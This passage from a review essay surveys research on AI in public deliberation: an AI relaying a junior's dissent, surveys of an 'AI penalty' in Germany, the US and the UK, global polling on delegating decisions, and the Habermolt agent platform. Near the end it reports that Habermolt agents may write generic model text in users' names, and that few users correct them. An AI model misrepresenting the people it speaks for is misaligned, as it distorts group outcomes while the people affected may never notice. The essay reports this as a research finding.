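The trial had no human interviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the process more or less legitimate. Follow-up interviews with 22 people give some idea of what they would accept. They were generally comfortable with AI collecting and summarising views, and some found it easier to talk to than a person who might judge them. They did not want it to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high. Several wanted to know how the system worked or how its makers had tested it for bias, and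 one feared that it might "change my words".

### Dissent in an AI's words

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines a situation in which such rewording was the purpose. The study put 96 Koreans into 24 groups of four for online discussions of workplace decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader. Three members of each group played seniors and one played a junior. The briefings steered the junior towards a bolder choice than the seniors', and the junior believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect their own pay.

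Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority view every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. Everyone knew which messages came from the AI, but only the junior knew that some of them expressed the junior's views. The researchers expected that hiding the source of these views would make dissent safer.

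It had the opposite effect. The juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The exit interviews suggest a reason. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Another said the words carried less weight because they did not come from a person. The junior then had to watch the group dismiss the junior's argument, and could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs. The group's decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time across all conditions.

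*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports as a finding that the majority discounted messages because it saw them as non-human. This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of interviews. The researchers never showed seniors the same message under a person's name, so they can't rule out that seniors would have ignored a junior's argument from any source. Only 12 juniors used the relay, so the sizes of the differences are also uncertain.

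The result does not contradict DeepMind's. The Habermas Machine treated everyone's opinion the same way and wrote on behalf of the whole group, so no member had an obvious reason to dismiss its statements as someone else's. The Korean system spoke for one weak member to three stronger ones, which is closer to delegation, and people can feel differently about that than about a statement written for the whole group.

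An AI's contributions can still be useful when people know they come from an AI. Juniors in the Korean study felt less marginalised when the AI made only its own arguments, even though everyone knew it was an AI. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot that adds missing arguments to a debate still widened the range of arguments when people knew it was AI. The juniors were more uneasy about authorship. One complained that the AI had put their idea too formally, and another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

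## Surveys of what people would let AI do in public decisions

Everyone in those tests had already agreed to take part. The organisers of a real assembly first have to persuade people to come, and most invitees will know little about the AI beyond a line or two in a letter. Surveys can show how people react at that point.

### The AI penalty in Germany

The most direct evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), which surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany in February 2025. The polling company Ipsos supplied the sample and matched it to the population on age, gender, region and education.

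The researchers wrote short descriptions of twelve tasks involved in running a deliberation, from selecting participants to translating what they say. Each person read six descriptions, chosen at random. Three described AI doing the task and three described humans doing it, in almost the same words. After each one, people rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also rated five statements about its quality, such as that the discussion would be fair and that they trusted the process.

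AI lowered willingness to take part by 0.30 points and rated quality by 0.29. Dividing by the spread of the answers gives the AI penalty in standard deviations:

Willingness: 0.30 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 0.15

Quality: 0.29 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 0.22

These effects are small, but organisers already struggle with other effects of this size. For example, people who were one standard deviation less interested in politics were about 0.23 points less willing to take part, whoever ran the session.

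The penalty appeared for summarising contributions, highlighting and structuring arguments, and adding up opinions, the tasks researchers usually consider AI best at. For fact-checking, people rated AI about the same as humans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find this surprising, because AI seemed to them less suited to checking facts than to sorting arguments.

People may have objected specifically to AI handling participants' own contributions, since they did not mind the fact-checking task, whose description also had AI summarising "material". This is a guess based on the wording of the tasks, and the comparison between tasks was exploratory, not planned in advance. Only about 460 people rated each version of a task, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.26 points on willingness, so the survey could easily have missed a modest penalty for fact-checking.

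The experiment also didn't test AI summaries checked by a person, the arrangement most organisers would choose. In every description, either AI or humans did the task, so the results can't show whether a human check would remove the penalty.

They do suggest that organisers may put some people off by telling them when and how a process uses AI, though participants in OpenAI's programme had wanted to know this.

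### Who would stay away

The size of the penalty depends on what people already think of AI. The researchers measured perceived risk with five statements, such as that AI will cause widespread unemployment or that people risk losing control over their lives as AI makes more decisions. Each extra point of perceived risk added 0.13 points to the penalty on willingness. One standard deviation on this scale is 1.33 points, so for people who are average in other respects:

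High perceived risk: 0.30 + 0.13 × 1.33 ≈ 0.47

Low perceived risk: 0.30 − 0.13 × 1.33 ≈ 0.13

By contrast, the penalty was smaller among people who expected AI to benefit society and among those who thought AI could have human qualities, such as a sense of humour. A person one standard deviation towards the sceptical end on all three measures would have a penalty of about 0.72, while a person equally far towards the other end would slightly prefer the AI version, by about 0.12.

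Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that people who see large benefits in AI are more willing to join an AI-run session than a human-run one, but their estimates don't support this for someone who is average in other respects. The penalty falls by only 0.07 for each point of perceived benefit, so it would be about 0.07 even for a person who gave the highest possible rating.

Their main worry is a new "deliberative divide", in which AI sceptics stay away from assemblies that use AI. The divide does not follow education or income, so an assembly that matches the census could still have too few sceptics. This would matter most when the assembly is discussing AI itself. In the Collective Dialogues vote on medical advice, for example, people who were worried about AI supported the policy far less than others, so losing them would have made the policy look more popular than it was.

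The penalty seems to conflict with the Habermas Machine results, in which participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the results differ because their respondents had only read about AI, whereas DeepMind's participants had used it. They argue that their result is still realistic, since people invited to a deliberation have usually not seen AI used in one either. Both findings could well be right, since the penalty concerns people's willingness to take part and DeepMind's result concerns what they think once they are there.

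It is less clear that familiarity with AI will solve the problem. Among Germans who used AI more often at work or at home, the penalty on willingness was only slightly smaller, and the penalty on quality was no smaller. But the survey did not test the effect of seeing AI summarise one's own argument fairly, which is a different experience from using a chatbot at work.

### Political outreach in the US and UK

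A year later, the same researchers looked for a penalty in political outreach. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK through Prolific. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to discuss it. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and would aim either to inform people or to persuade them. Each person read only one version.

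The table shows the average effect of using a chatbot instead of a human, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

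There was a penalty on five of the six ratings in both countries, but none on willingness to take part. The penalty on acceptability was about 0.4 standard deviations, larger than either German effect.

AI did not reduce willingness in the US or the UK. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think this is because few people there wanted to talk to an opposing campaign in the first place, which left little room for a drop. That can't be the whole explanation, because average willingness was 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, not far below the 3.95 in Germany, where AI did reduce it. The study design may also have mattered. Each German participant rated both AI and human versions, which invites comparison, while each American and British participant saw only one, as people who receive a real invitation do.

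Behind the American average, people also differed by how risky they thought AI was. Those one standard deviation above the mean in perceived risk were about 0.2 points less willing to talk to the chatbot than to the human, while those one standard deviation below it were about 0.2 points more willing. This looks like the German divide without the overall penalty, though the estimate is uncertain and the British data did not show it. In the UK, people who normally avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, which gives some support to the hope that AI could bring in people who find it hard to discuss politics with a stranger.

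People objected to AI in campaigns even when its purpose was harmless. In the UK, using a chatbot lowered expected positive impact by about 0.5 points when the campaign only wanted to inform people and by about 0.1 when it wanted to persuade them. People already had a low opinion of the persuasive campaign, so adding AI lowered it less. In the US, the drop was similar for both. These results may not fully apply to citizens' assemblies, because a chatbot from the other side may annoy people in ways that a neutral facilitator would not. Even so, organisers should not assume that people will accept AI because its purpose is good.

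The results also show why turnout is a poor measure of legitimacy. A council could switch to AI, get as many replies as before and conclude that nobody minded, even though residents now thought less of the council.

### Help with decisions

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked more directly what role people want AI to have. The ninth round of its Global Dialogues, for which CIP gives no date, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, recruited through Prolific. 67% were under 35, and CIP warns that the group was unusually urban and digitally engaged. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to world opinion, but the differences between them are informative.

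When asked how they would most like their community to handle decisions, 49.7% of respondents chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, and 8.4% chose a human who decides for them. Much of the resistance is therefore to giving up the decision, whether to an AI or a person.

The same pattern appeared when CIP asked about common ground, which the Habermas Machine is designed to find. While 38.0% said people should use AI to find common ground whenever that might be useful, only 13.5% would base new policy or rules on the common ground AI identified. Many people would apparently welcome an AI mediator's statement as something to discuss but not as a decision.

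CIP also asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, because the question already assumes it. A popular explanation in every demographic group was that humans should decide because they are the ones who live with the results.

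Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. Some people probably think AI would govern well but has no right to, but the figures don't show that this view is common. Since 65.8% said "never", the other 34.2% could include nearly everyone who rated AI above politicians. Agreement may also reflect a low opinion of politicians more than a high opinion of AI. Nearly half the participants (48.7%) said that a main reason they don't have a say in community decisions is that their view would not change anything.

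On help with decisions, the CIP survey seems to contradict the German experiment. In all four areas for which CIP gives figures, more people wanted help from AI than from humans. For decisions on local spending, 47.8% wanted help from AI and 28.0% from humans. Likely reasons include the young, online sample and where the respondents live. A Gallup survey of 37 countries found that optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, but that Western countries were very worried (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

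Support probably also depends on the kind of help AI gives. CIP asked about AI that explains an issue to the person who will decide, while the Germans objected to AI that sorts and condenses what everyone has said. A person whose point is left out of a summary loses some influence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies by Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), likewise reports more support for AI that adds to human abilities than for AI that replaces human judgment.

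In CIP's most hopeful result, 77.2% said that a personal report from an AI, explaining what a community decision would mean for their household, would make them more likely to take part. But the question included no human-written report for comparison, so people may want the information whether or not it comes from an AI.

The leaders of AI companies also disagree about handing decisions to AI. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping people in charge. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that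 he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as designing a drug. It also reported that Axios, which had published the original report, stood by it.

### Letting an AI speak for you

Delegation means letting AI speak or decide for a person rather than help them do so. In the Global Dialogue, 30.6% of respondents were comfortable with AI generating their arguments and 26.6% with AI representing them. Only 9.5% would let an AI attend a meeting in their place. These are minorities, but a quarter of a city's residents could still be a large number of people.

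*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example, a public website called Habermolt. The team includes Michiel Bakker, who also worked on the Habermas Machine. That system still requires people to be present to read, write and vote, and the team wanted to remove this requirement.

On Habermolt, a person's AI agent first interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then work without them, looking through open discussions at intervals the user sets and joining those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed group statements, and can propose one of its own. The Schulze method, the voting rule in the Habermas Machine, picks a winner from the agents' rankings. Users can change anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows them the action that another AI model rates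 as most likely to misrepresent them.

A Habermolt agent can take a position on a question its user has never considered, in a discussion the user does not know about. This goes well beyond what many of the 26.6% who would let AI represent their arguments may have had in mind, as they might have imagined giving it those arguments first. It is closer to sending an AI to a meeting, which far fewer people accepted.

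Some signs suggest that the agents do not represent individuals very well. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.745 when agents wrote opinions on their own and 0.649 when they had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The agents may have been writing what the language model usually produces on the subject instead of their users' views. However, the comparison included only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and similarity is an indirect measure, since people who agree will also write similar opinions. It would be better to ask users whether their agents' opinions matched their own.

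The safeguard is that users can correct their agents, but they rarely do. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many had probably not looked. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort a result while giving the appearance of wide participation, and that the people affected might never notice. Correcting an agent's notes changes only what it writes in future, so even an attentive user would have to find and fix each earlier opinion separately.
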